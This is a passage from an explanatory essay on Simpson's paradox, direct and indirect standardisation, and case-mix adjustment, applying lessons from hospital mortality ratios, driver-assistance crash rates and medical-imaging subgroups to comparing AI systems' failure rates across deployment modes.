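In the second medical case, the separate figures may be the misleading ones. *Simpson's Paradox* (Reintjes, de Boer and colleagues, 2000) examined urinary tract infections in 3,519 gynaecology patients at eight Dutch hospitals. Some patients had received antibiotics as a precaution. The study divided the hospitals into two groups of four, those with infection rates up to 2.5% and those with higher rates.

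| | Low-infection hospitals | High-infection hospitals | All eight hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | 20 of 1,113 infected (1.8%) | 22 of 166 infected (13.3%) | 42 of 1,279 infected (3.3%) |
| No antibiotics | 5 of 720 infected (0.7%) | 99 of 1,520 infected (6.5%) | 104 of 2,240 infected (4.6%) |

Patients who received antibiotics had fewer infections overall but more infections in each group of hospitals. About 87% of the patients who received antibiotics were in low-infection hospitals, compared with 32% of those who received none.

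Grouping the hospitals by infection rate is questionable because infection is also the outcome of the study. A hospital may have few infections because its patients are at low risk, or because it gives many of them antibiotics that work. Within the low-infection group, patients on antibiotics would tend to come from hospitals whose patients were at higher risk to begin with, which would make the antibiotics look worse than they are. AI evaluators could make the same mistake by sorting tasks into easy and hard based on how often the models they are comparing failed.

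The reversal also appears when the hospitals are not grouped by infection rate. Reintjes and colleagues compared patients within each of the eight hospitals and combined the results. Patients on antibiotics were 3.5 times as likely to have an infection, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 5.6.

Even this comparison probably gives the wrong answer about antibiotics. Randomised trials have found that the drugs help prevent these infections, so Reintjes and colleagues consider the pooled result closer to the truth. They suggest that two distortions roughly cancelled each other out in the pooled data. Doctors tend to give antibiotics to patients at higher risk, which makes the drugs look harmful. Hospitals that use more antibiotics may also take other precautions, which makes the drugs look protective. Separating the patients by hospital removes the effect of the other precautions but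 leaves the effect of the doctors' choices.

Norton and Divine (2015), in *Simpson's paradox … and how to avoid it*, interpret the same figures the opposite way. In their account, a biostatistician separates the data and convinces a health professional not to use the antibiotics. The trials make the original researchers' reading more convincing. But the pooled rate was closer to the truth only because two errors happened to offset each other, so this case is not a reason to trust pooled rates in general.

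### Which table to trust

The kidney stone and antibiotic tables have the same arithmetic pattern, but the separate figures are probably better in one case and the pooled figures in the other. The counts alone therefore cannot show which figures to use. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, treats this choice as a question of which factors to adjust for, and warns against relying on statistical criteria to decide.

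The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, offers a rule called the back-door criterion. Suppose an analyst wants to know how a choice X affects an outcome Y. Separating the data by a third factor Z gives the right answer if Z is not an effect of X and if doing so removes every link between X and Y other than the effect of X itself. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probability of the outcome is then

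P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z)

The sum covers every value z of the third factor, and do(X) means that someone sets X for all cases instead of observing it. For AI systems, X could be the choice of model, Y a failure and Z the deployment mode. The formula then gives each mode the same weight for both models, a method called standardisation.

For example, a company might use one model for chat and another for unattended coding. The mode affects both which model does the work and how likely the work is to go wrong, just as stone size affected both the choice of operation and its success. To find out which model is safer, the company should compare them within each mode.

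If the third factor is an effect of the choice, separating by it can hide a real difference. Norton and Divine illustrate this with an invented trial that randomly assigns 2,000 patients with septic shock to two treatments. On treatment A, 86% survive, compared with 70% on treatment B. On both treatments, half of the patients with low blood pressure after 24 hours survive, as do 90% of the others, so separating the patients by blood pressure makes the treatments look equally good. Treatment A saves lives by preventing low blood pressure, which only 100 of the 1,000 patients on A have after 24 hours, compared with 500 of the 1,000 on B. The pooled comparison is therefore correct because it includes this benefit.

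Separating results by something that both the choice and the outcome influence can also create a link where none exists. Pearl, citing the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán and colleagues, notes that this happened in one of the statistician Edward Simpson's own examples from 1951. Two unrelated features of playing cards appeared connected once the pack was divided by a mark that depended on both. A developer could make this error by studying only the runs its staff had investigated, if staff were more likely to investigate failures and also more likely to investigate runs of a particular model.

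Pearl also explains why a reversal at first seems impossible. If an action makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup, it must make it more likely overall, as long as the action does not change the subgroups' relative sizes. A buyer who knows that model B is safer in every mode can therefore choose it without knowing how often each mode is used, but only if switching to B does not change how people use the system.

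Dong, Cai and Zhao argue in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* that confounding, in which a common cause distorts a comparison, cannot explain every reversal. Some questions are also not about causes. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a larger share of known cases died in Italy than in China, although the share was higher in China in every age group. Someone who only wants to know what share of Italian cases died needs the overall rate, while someone who wants to know whether a patient of a given age was worse off in Italy needs the rates by age group.

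### Models that choose when to use tools

Many agents decide whether to use a tool for each request. Suppose evaluators give two models the same 1,000 requests and the same tools, then separate the runs by whether the model used a tool. These numbers are also invented.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Used tools | 20 of 200 failed (10%) | 64 of 800 failed (8%) |
| Only wrote text | 8 of 800 failed (1%) | 1 of 200 failed (0.5%) |
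| All runs | 28 of 1,000 failed (2.8%) | 65 of 1,000 failed (6.5%) |

Model D looks safer than C both when the models use tools and when they don't, but overall it fails more than twice as often on the same requests. D uses tools four times as often as C. This tendency to act is D's greatest weakness, and it is part of the model's behaviour, much as preventing low blood pressure was part of treatment A's effect. Separating the results by tool use would remove the effect of this tendency from the comparison. Because both models received the same requests and tools, the pooled rates are the right ones to compare.

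The separate rates do not compare the models on similar work. Model C might use tools only when a request clearly needs them, while D also uses them for simple questions. D's lower failure rate with tools could then reflect easier requests. Cartagena and Teixeira's comparison of runs with at least one tool call has the same weakness, because each model's tool use determined which of its runs counted.

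Separating runs by tool use still helps explain why a model fails. If D used tools as rarely as C and its failure rates within each group stayed the same, it would fail in 2% of runs instead of 6.5%. Its developer might therefore try to make D use tools less often before trying to make it use them better. The 2% estimate is rough, because the requests that D still handled with tools might be the hardest ones.

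Evaluators can avoid the problem by defining modes only by settings they chose before the run. Some features, such as the number of agents, can be either a setting or a decision by the model. If a developer requires a team of five agents, that number is part of the deployment mode. If one agent decides to start four others, the number is an effect of the model, and separating results by that number could hide a tendency to create risky teams.

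### Reversals over time

A developer's models can become safer in every mode while the overall failure rate in use rises. The next version of the model in the invented dilution example might fail half as often in each mode, but the overall rate could still rise if people meanwhile hand more of their work to agents.

| Mode | Failure rate, old version | Failure rate, new version | Share of use, old version | Share of use, new version |
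|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.2% | 0.1% | 60% | 20% |
| Supervised tool use | 2% | 1% | 30% | 40% |
| Unattended runs | 20% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| All uses | 2.72% | 4.42% | 100% | 100% |

The overall rate rises by more than half, from 2.72% to 4.42%. A smaller shift in use would also raise it. If supervised tool use stayed at 30%, the new version would have the higher overall rate once unattended runs exceeded about 24% of use.

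How much of the increase the new version caused depends on why people changed how they used the model. If they would have moved to unattended runs anyway, the new version prevented half of the failures that the old one would have caused in the new mix. But people may leave a model unattended because it seems more reliable. The increase would then be partly a consequence of the release, and comparing the versions only within each mode would leave that part out. Anthropic observed that people used Claude Mythos Preview more autonomously than earlier models, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove that greater reliability was the reason. A developer can also cause the shift directly by changing a default setting, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

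This example shows only that such a reversal is possible. No developer appears to have published incident rates by mode over a long enough period to show whether one has occurred. But there is evidence that the mix of work given to coding agents changes over time. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. People accepted 82.1% of those for documentation and 66.1% of those for new features. Between the early and late parts of the study, the share of pull requests that were for new features rose by 9.8 percentage points for Devin and 18.4 for Claude Code, although the sample for Claude Code was small.

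Devin's acceptance rate still rose by an average of 0.77 points a week over 32 weeks. Pinna and colleagues suggest that this trend may understate its improvement, because its work had shifted towards a type of task with a lower acceptance rate. They cannot rule out other explanations for the rise, such as users learning to work with it better. If the shift had been larger or the improvement smaller, the overall rate could have fallen even as Devin improved at each type of task.

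### Evidence from AI systems

No full reversal between two models appears to have been documented in AI safety results. This may be partly because developers often run the same tests on each of their models, which rules out a reversal caused by the test mix. Such a reversal is still possible in comparisons based on real use or on tests run by different developers, because the mix can differ between models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which reversals occurred in no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables. But people do not assign work to AI systems at random, so this figure is weak evidence of how often reversals occur in practice.

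Other kinds of misleading result can resemble Simpson's paradox. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models to show less gender bias. Overall accuracy improved on most types of bias they tested, but all three models became less accurate on ambiguous questions about physical appearance. Each type of bias had the same questions before and after training, half of them ambiguous, so the mix of questions had not changed, and gains on some questions had outweighed losses on others.

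A model's safety ranking can also change because of the grader. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models using twelve differently worded prompts for the language model that judged their answers. The safest and least safe models kept their places, but some in the middle changed order with the wording, even though the answers and the test mix stayed the same.

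The closest real example concerns human involvement in AI-written code, though it measures how often projects accepted the code, not how safe the code was. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. Some carried a label naming a co-author, usually a person. The table shows acceptance rates for pull requests with and without the label.

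| Agent | Share of all pull requests | Share with the label | Accepted with label | Accepted without label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.9% | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Copilot | 14.8% | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Devin | 14.4% | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% |
| Cursor | 4.6% | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code | 1.4% | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% |
| All agents | 100% | 32.0% | 53.8% | 79.8% |

In the pooled figures, human co-authorship appears to reduce acceptance by 26 percentage points, but for four of the five agents, projects accepted pull requests labelled as human co-authored more often than those without the label. Codex accounts for most of the pooled gap because it submitted almost two thirds of the pull requests, had a high acceptance rate and rarely used the label. The result doesn't meet the strict definition of Simpson's paradox, because the difference for Codex is in the same direction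 as the pooled one, although Yu and colleagues call it a textbook case. Only the differences for Copilot and Devin are clearly larger than chance would explain.

These large differences also shrank in further comparisons. Within the same software projects, Devin's advantage from co-authorship fell from 33.5 points to 1.6. Copilot's advantage was still 36.2 points, but it fell to 4.8 among pull requests with more than one commit (a saved set of changes). This last comparison included only 38 Copilot pull requests without the label, too few to detect a difference smaller than about 22 points.

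Yu and colleagues treat the number of commits as a source of distortion because many of Copilot's unlabelled pull requests were unfinished drafts with a single commit. But a human co-author may also add commits. The number of commits would then be partly an effect of co-authorship, and the 4.8-point figure could leave out some of the benefit of human help.

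## Case-mix adjustment and what it cannot repair

Hospital statisticians adjust death rates for differences in case mix to make comparisons fairer, and AI evaluators could adjust failure rates for deployment mode in the same way. Of the two main methods, the one hospitals use most can give very different scores to two systems whose failure rates match in every mode.

### Direct and indirect standardisation

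Direct standardisation, the method introduced with the back-door criterion, applies each provider's own rates to one common mix of cases. If provider h fails at a rate of pₕₖ in stratum k, and stratum k makes up a share cₖ of the common mix, the standardised rate is

Dₕ = Σ cₖpₕₖ

Indirect standardisation keeps each provider's own mix and compares its failures with the number that would be normal for those cases. An analyst takes a reference rate eₖ for each stratum, such as the national average, and multiplies it by the provider's number of cases, nₕₖ. For hospitals, dividing the actual deaths by the expected deaths gives the standardised mortality ratio (SMR):

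SMRₕ = Σ nₕₖpₕₖ / Σ nₕₖeₖ

An SMR above 1 means that more patients died than expected. Many publications multiply the ratio by 100, so 120 means 20% more deaths than expected.

An evaluator can calculate the same ratio for AI failures. In this invented example, the reference failure rates are 1% in chat and 10% for agents. Systems E and F both fail 1% of the time in chat and 20% as agents.

| | System E | System F |
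|---|---|---|
| Chat cases | 990 | 500 |
| Agent cases | 10 | 500 |
| Actual failures | 11.9 | 105 |
| Expected failures | 10.9 | 55 |
| Ratio of actual to expected | 1.09 | 1.91 |

E and F are equally safe in each mode, but E looks almost normal and F looks almost twice as bad as it should be. E's score hides that its agents fail twice as often as the reference. Direct standardisation gives both systems the same failure rate. If the common mix is half chat and half agents, that rate is 10.5%, compared with 5.5% at the reference rates.

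The scores differ because the ratio is a weighted average of pₖ/eₖ, the provider's rate in each stratum relative to the reference. Each stratum is weighted by its expected failures. Both systems have a relative rate of 1 for chat and 2 for agents. Chat accounts for 91% of E's expected failures, so E's score is close to 1, while agents account for 91% of F's, so F's score is close to 2. The mix affects a provider's score unless the provider's rate is the same multiple of the reference in every stratum.

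Statisticians have known about this weakness since at least 1934, when G. U. Yule wrote that indirect standardisation "is not fully a method of standardization at all" (quoted in Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer, 2021, *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*). Yule considered it safe only for comparing a single pair of populations, such as one hospital and the reference population.

Hospitals still use indirect standardisation because it needs only the total number of failures and the number of cases in each stratum from each provider. Direct standardisation needs a reliable rate for every provider in every stratum. System E's agent rate comes from two failures in ten cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 51%. Those ten cases determine half of System E's result in the common mix.

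### Identical care, different scores

Real differences in case mix are large enough to cause this problem. If all 33 children's intensive care units in the UK and Ireland had treated each type of patient equally well, but with their actual patient mixes from 2009 to 2011, their SMRs would still have ranged from 1.07 to 1.21 in one plausible scenario, and from 1.00 to 1.09 in the mildest of four scenarios. Marang-van de Mheen and Shojania concluded in the title of their BMJ Quality & Safety editorial that performance measurement "can fail even with perfect risk adjustment".

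The differences can be larger between units that do different work. Evans, Seaton and Manktelow (2013), in *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios*, studied 7,243 very premature babies in 11 British neonatal units. They took the death rates of one unit, applied them to the babies in another, and compared the two SMRs. A fair measure would have given a ratio of 1 every time. Among the three units that provided the full range of intensive care, the ratios were between 0.92 and 1.00, but across all pairs they ranged from 0.79 to 1.68. The highest ratios used the death rates of a unit with only 11 deaths, so they may overstate the problem.

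Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013) found in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* that differences in case mix had mostly small effects on the standardized mortality ratios (SMRs) of 61 Dutch hospitals. When they recalculated each hospital's SMR as if it had the average share of urgent admissions, no SMR changed by more than 5.5%, and no hospital changed category (better than expected, as expected or worse than expected). When they instead gave each hospital the average mix of other illnesses, eight hospitals changed category. One hospital's SMR rose from 95 to 123, and its rank fell from 23rd to 57th. They varied only one factor at a time, so the combined effect could be larger.

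Chat and agent use probably differ more than two general hospitals do, so these mild Dutch results are little reassurance for AI comparisons.

Roessler and colleagues set out five requirements that a fair measure of hospital deaths should meet, and tested two versions of the standardized mortality ratio (SMR) against them. The first version takes its expected death rates from other hospitals' data (an external reference), and the second takes them from the hospitals being compared (an internal reference).

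| Requirement | External reference | Internal reference |
|---|---|---|
| A higher death rate in any class of patients worsens the score | Met | Not met |
| The mix of patients does not affect the score | Not met | Not met |
| The size of the hospital does not affect the score | Met | Not met |
| Hospitals with equal death rates in every class get equal scores | Not met | Not met |
| A hospital that is at least as good in every class, and better in one, ranks higher | Not met | Not met |

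The last requirement matters most to someone choosing between systems. Suppose a third system, G, has the same mix as F but fails less often, at 0.9% in chat and 15% as an agent. Its ratio is 1.45, worse than E's 1.09, even though G is safer than E in both modes. Adjustment can therefore produce the kind of reversal it is meant to prevent.

With an internal reference, a hospital's score can improve when more of its patients die. In one of Roessler and colleagues' invented examples, a single hospital treats all the patients of one class, so its own death rate becomes the expected rate for that class. If none of these patients die, the hospital's SMR is about 1.51 because of its poor results with other patients. If all of them die, its SMR falls to about 1.06. A developer that ran nearly all the unattended agents in an industry comparison could benefit in the same way.

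Roessler and colleagues used only invented data, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. They recommend using external references and reporting how much patients differ between hospitals.

### Differences in how hospitals record illness

Adjustment also depends on accurate records of how ill the patients were. Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*, describe two hypothetical hospitals with the same patients, the same care and 1,500 deaths each. One records its patients' other illnesses fully and the other leaves many out. The second hospital's patients look healthier on paper, so its expected deaths fall from 1,500 to 743 and its SMR is 202, compared with 100 for the first. Adjustment therefore makes the second hospital look about twice as deadly as the first, when the unadjusted death counts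 correctly showed no difference.

Mohammed and colleagues call this the constant risk fallacy, the mistaken assumption that a recorded risk factor means the same thing everywhere. It can also occur when the records are accurate. Emergency patients are usually very ill, but some hospitals also admit people with minor problems as emergencies. The adjustment then overestimates how many high-risk patients those hospitals have.

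To check whether this happened in practice, Mohammed and colleagues examined four hospitals in the English West Midlands with published SMRs from 88 to 143. They tested whether each risk factor had the same relation to death in every hospital as in the national model. Sex and social deprivation did. The index of other illnesses did not in the first two years, but the discrepancy shrank as the hospitals recorded more diagnoses per patient, which suggests that incomplete records had caused it. The hospital with the lowest SMR had recorded the most illness, although its other figures did not suggest that its patients were sicker.

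Emergency admission failed the test in every year. The share of emergency patients who went home or died on the day they arrived ranged from 10.4% to 20.4%. About 46 in 1,000 of these patients died, compared with 107 in 1,000 of those who stayed longer. At these average rates, moving from the lowest share to the highest would reduce the death rate among emergency patients by only about 6%. That is far too little to explain SMRs ranging from 88 to 143, so other causes must have contributed, possibly including differences in care.

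The statisticians who had developed the English method made a similar objection. Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009), in *Monitoring mortality*, accepted that poor records affect the SMR but argued that the size of the effect is what matters, and called the two-hospital example extreme and artificial. Later evidence on sepsis partly supports them. According to *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, hospital billing and administrative codes captured a median of only 53% of patients' true risk factors. Yet death rates adjusted with these codes correlated at 0.91 with rates adjusted using the full medical charts. The correlation fell to 0.09 when the codes also determined which patients counted as having sepsis.

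For AI systems, the corresponding error would be to miss failures or assign them to the wrong mode, and the sepsis result suggests that this could do more damage than imprecise ratings of task difficulty. Difficulty ratings can still mislead if each developer makes its own. A developer that rates routine tasks as hard, even in good faith, raises its expected failures and lowers its ratio. A useful check from Mohammed and colleagues is whether the recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. The patient's age would not change, but the number of illnesses on record might. Likewise, two developers should agree on whether an agent had access to a shell, but they may disagree on whether its task was difficult.

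### The SMR as a screening tool

The SMR can be defended even if it does not rank hospitals correctly, because it is easy to calculate from existing records and can help a regulator decide where to look first. A letter in response to *How to adjust for case-mix when comparing outcomes across healthcare providers* adds that a high SMR can show where training or new guidelines would help the most patients. Pouw and colleagues mention an argument that the SMR suits a public authority because it reflects the patients a hospital actually treats, while a directly standardised rate is more useful to a patient choosing a hospital.

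On this view, System F's higher ratio is informative. F and E have the same faults, but F causes 105 failures in 1,000 cases and E causes about 12. Fixing F's agents would prevent far more harm than fixing E's, as long as the two mixes stay the same.

The defenders' best-known case is the hospital trust in Mid Staffordshire, England, which had an SMR of 127 in 2005–06. *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, a critique of such comparisons, acknowledges that the high death rate led the Healthcare Commission, then the regulator, to open its investigation. An inquiry later exposed very poor care, so it was right to investigate the high figure, whatever the faults of the method.

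Scott, Brand and colleagues (2011), in *Using hospital standardised mortality ratios to assess quality of care*, see the case differently. Mid Staffordshire's SMR had been high for at least three years before the inquiry exposed the poor standards, which the staff already knew about. At least 21 other British hospitals had SMRs above 100, which is unremarkable because 100 is the average, but seven of them had been above Mid Staffordshire's level for at least five years. The case therefore shows that the SMR can lead people to discover bad care, but it provides little evidence of how often a high SMR means bad care.

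The trust's SMR then fell from 127 to 93 in two years. Scott and colleagues doubt that better care explains most of the drop, because it happened so quickly. They suspect changes in which patients the trust admitted and how it recorded them. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* reports that a 2009 hospital guide listed the trust among the five most improved at about the time the regulator was calling it "appalling".

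A screening tool can also miss bad hospitals. Scott and colleagues cite a simulation based on 190 American hospitals in which a quarter of the deaths at poor hospitals were preventable, yet almost two thirds of those hospitals had no significant rise in their SMR. Different adjustment methods also flag different hospitals. In another American study, 28 hospitals had more deaths than expected by one method, but 12 of them had fewer than expected by at least one other. A high SMR can justify an investigation, but a normal one should not rule it out. System E, with a ratio of 1.09, would pass such a screen.

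Scott and colleagues prefer to follow a single hospital over time, with separate figures for each diagnosis. This avoids most differences between hospitals, although the expected deaths can still change. At a hospital trust in Shropshire, the SMR rose from 99 to 118 in one year. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) investigates the rise by plotting actual and expected deaths separately. Roessler and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a change in the SMR can come mainly from the expected deaths. A developer that tracks a failure ratio across versions could plot actual and expected failures separately to check whether its model had changed or only the expected number of failures.

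### Direct risk standardisation

*Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) proposes a way to keep the common weights of direct standardisation without needing patients of every type at every hospital. The data covered about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals. The adjustment model distinguished more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics, and every hospital lacked patients with some of those combinations.

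Such gaps can reverse a comparison. In one of their invented examples, a hospital that admits no children has death rates 20% higher than another hospital's for both adults and the elderly. If the calculation leaves out the missing group, the worse hospital has a standardised rate of 12 deaths per 100 admissions and the better one has 15. A developer that had never tested unattended runs could gain the same advantage. Rescaling the remaining weights gives the worse hospital a rate of 16, which corrects the order but still understates the difference.

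Nicholl and colleagues group patients by their overall risk of death instead of by their characteristics:

1. Fit a statistical model to all hospitals' data and predict each patient's risk.
2. Sort the patients into about ten risk categories with roughly equal numbers of deaths.
3. Calculate each hospital's actual death rate in each category.
4. Combine these rates using the same weights for every hospital, usually each category's share of all patients.

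The formula for Dₕ still applies, with risk categories as the strata. An 80-year-old having a planned operation and a younger emergency patient can now be in the same category, which leaves far fewer categories empty.

Two of the eight hospitals that ranked worst under ordinary direct standardisation were not among the worst 40 under the new method. But the new results were very close to the SMRs, probably because these hospitals had similar patients. Nicholl and colleagues say they do not know how different the case mixes must be before their method is clearly better. They also think the choice of risk model probably matters more than the method of standardisation.

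The method has a further drawback for AI systems because a risk category can combine several deployment modes. Suppose that one category contains 90 difficult chat requests and 10 simple agent tasks, all with a predicted failure rate of 5%. If a system fails on 5% of the chat requests and 30% of the agent tasks, its overall failure rate for the category is 7.5%. The comparison between systems may be fair, but the average still hides the high failure rate on agent tasks. The evaluator could instead create risk categories within each mode, but would then need enough cases in every mode.

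### Crash rates of driver assistance

Driver assistance shows how much adjustment can change a published safety claim. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. In 2018 Tesla began publishing the average number of miles between crashes with and without Autopilot. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) calculated that cars using Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile, on average, than cars using only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

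But drivers used the two modes on different roads. In a study of a small group of cars, 93% of the distance driven with Autopilot was on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of the distance driven manually. Goodall treated these roads as motorways. In a large American study, ordinary drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on motorways.

To compare the modes on the same roads, Goodall adjusted both to the national mix of 28% motorway driving. If r is the published crash rate, f is the share of miles on motorways, and m is the crash rate on other roads divided by the rate on motorways, the adjusted rate is

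r × (0.28 + 0.72m) / (f + (1 − f)m)

The table shows crashes per 100 million miles in the first quarter of 2021.

| | Miles on motorways | Published rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 93% | 23.9 | 38.6 |
| Active safety features only | 30% | 48.8 | 49.5 |

Autopilot's advantage in that quarter fell from 51% to 22%. Over all eleven quarters, the average advantage fell from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters Autopilot had the higher adjusted rate.

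Goodall also adjusted for age, because Tesla owners are more often between 50 and 70, and less often under 40, than other American drivers. This raised the estimated crash rates by about 11%. The adjustment applies to both modes, so it does not cancel the remaining 10% advantage. It would matter in a comparison between Tesla drivers and the general public, but Goodall could not make one because Tesla's definition of a crash was unclear.

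The largest uncertainty is the ratio m, which Goodall had to take from people driving ordinary cars because Tesla did not publish separate rates by type of road. If Autopilot crashed ten times as often on city streets as on motorways, the published rate of 23.9 would become about 110 after adjustment, more than twice the manual rate. The adjustment therefore assumes how Autopilot's crash rate on city streets compares with its rate on motorways, which is what someone who wants to use it in a city most needs to know. The road data were limited too. They came from only 25 Teslas, mostly driven around Boston, and not every road with a 55-mile-per-hour limit is a motorway. Drivers also often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a motorway, which are riskier moments.

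In January 2023 Tesla revised its past figures and merged its two categories of driving without Autopilot into one. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, found that the combined rate was close to the old rate for driving without active safety features. For the first quarter of 2021 it was 101.6 crashes per 100 million miles, while the old rates were 48.8 with those features and 102.2 without them. This is surprising because automatic emergency braking turns on at the start of every drive, so most driving without Autopilot should count as driving with active safety features. Autopilot appeared to crash 79% less often in that quarter when compared with the new combined rate. Goodall could not determine why the combined rate was so high without knowing the number of miles in each category. American regulators require manufacturers to report severe crashes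 involving systems like Autopilot, but not the miles driven.

More recently, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), all from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, used police-reported crashes and mileage from four American states to calculate separate human crash rates for motorways and surface streets. Evaluators who have benchmarks like these, along with an automated system's own crashes and mileage by type of road, don't have to assume a value for m.

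### Comparison and permission

Even a perfect adjustment shows only which provider does better with the same cases, but someone deciding whether to approve a particular use needs to know whether that use is safe enough.

Suppose that existing systems fail in 20% of unattended runs and a new one fails in 10%. The new system's ratio is 0.5 because it fails at half the rate of its rivals. But a company that starts 1,000 unattended runs a week would still have about 100 failures. If the company accepts a failure rate of at most 1%, it should not use any of these systems unattended. A ratio of 2 can be harmless by comparison if it means 2 failures in 10,000 cases instead of 1.

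Expected rates also come from the performance of existing systems. If all of those systems are dangerous when nobody approves their actions, the expected rate for that mode will be high. A typical system will then score about 1 despite being dangerous, so the adjustment will hide a danger that the company needs to see.

Hospitals have a better reason than AI companies to adjust for difficult cases. A dying patient needs care somewhere, and it would be unfair to blame a hospice because most of its patients die. But a company can decide not to run an agent unattended. Deployment mode is then X in the back-door criterion, the variable whose effect the company wants to measure, and adjusting for it would remove that effect.

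Whether to adjust for task difficulty depends on the purpose. To find out how many failures come from the lack of human approval, a company should compare supervised and unattended runs on equally hard tasks. To decide whether to allow unattended runs, it needs the unadjusted failure rate on the tasks it would really hand over, because a deleted database does the same damage whether the task was easy or hard.

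The same distinction arises with automated vehicles. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that whether to allow a vehicle on public roads should depend on regulatory, legal and ethical considerations as well as technical safety engineering. For example, a car that crashes less often than human drivers on average could still be unacceptable if it repeatedly hit people in wheelchairs.

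A company can use both kinds of figure in the same decision. It can first rule out every system whose unadjusted failure rate in the intended mode exceeds its limit, then use directly standardised rates to choose among the rest.

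## Choosing which modes to separate, and measuring the small ones

An evaluator who holds each deployment mode to its own limit needs a failure rate for each mode, and must first decide how finely to divide them. Suppose a company records six yes-or-no features of every run: whether the agent has a shell, whether it can reach the internet, whether a person approves its actions, whether a classifier can block them, whether the run lasts more than an hour, and whether several agents work together. These features make 2⁶ = 64 combinations, or cells. If 10,000 tests were spread evenly, each cell would get about 156.

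### Reasons to separate two modes

It makes sense to separate two groups of runs when a plausible mechanism would make one fail more often. For example, prompt injection needs outside text, so an agent that reads web pages faces attacks that cannot reach an agent working only on its owner's files. Modes that fail equally often can still be worth separating if their failures differ in severity. Deleting the wrong directory does far more damage on a production server than in a disposable copy. A company also needs separate failure rates for modes it can allow or forbid separately, such as supervised and unattended runs.

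A feature that meets none of these conditions, such as the day of the week, can stay pooled. The company in the example might end up with five or six modes instead of 64.

The joint government exercise had to group its tasks by risk scenario because correct behaviour differed between scenarios. Refusing a malicious request counted as a pass, but refusing a harmless one counted as a fail. A further split by source would have been much less useful because AgentHarm, one of several public benchmarks from which Seah and colleagues took their tasks, supplied only four of the tasks on leaks of sensitive information.

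Evaluators should choose the strata before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever division looks best. They also have to record the relevant features of every test. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises marking out subsets within the test data, and notes that the US Food and Drug Administration expects results by subset before it approves a medical AI product.

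### Dangerous groups that nobody labelled

Even carefully chosen strata cover only the differences someone has thought of. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for data that contain important unlabeled subgroups. Its clearest example is a model built to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

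The table shows accuracy as AUC, the chance that the model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it.

| | Share of pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 |
| All cases | 100% | 0.87 |

The model had apparently learned to detect the tube. It did worst on patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who most needed a diagnosis because the condition can kill. A treated pneumothorax is usually harmless. The overall figure of 0.87 matched earlier published results and did not reveal this weakness.

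A second model found 98.1% of hip fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones. The test set contained 38 subtle fractures, so the model missed about four. The 95% confidence interval for its miss rate on subtle fractures runs from about 4% to 24%.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried several ways of finding such groups. Specialists can list the relevant subgroups in advance and label every test case, but they will miss any they did not think of. They can instead search the errors for patterns, as the radiologist did, although a rare group may produce too few errors to notice. Software can sort the cases into clusters by the model's internal features and compare the clusters' error rates. This worked for pneumothorax, where 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, however, the clusters barely differed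 in the subgroups they contained.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026) explains that clustering can fail because a network learns during training to ignore details that should not affect its answer, such as how a machine took the image. If those details cause the errors, the network's internal features may not reveal them.

Researchers now cluster the failures of language models. *ProbeLLM* (2026) converts each failed case, including the model's answer and the checker's verdict, into a list of numbers, so that similar failures have similar numbers. It then groups the failures, and a language model describes each group. *ProbeAgent* (2026) adds a check that the description fits every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside it. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a language model read transcripts of failed conversations between agents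 and described what had gone wrong in each one, without a list of possible causes to choose from. Clustering these descriptions produced 16 themes.

The boundaries between such groups can be blurred. *FailureScope* (2026) sorted test tasks into 25 clusters, mainly by which models failed on them. The pattern of failures was too strong to result only from some models failing more often than others. But the clusters scored only 0.119 on a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1.

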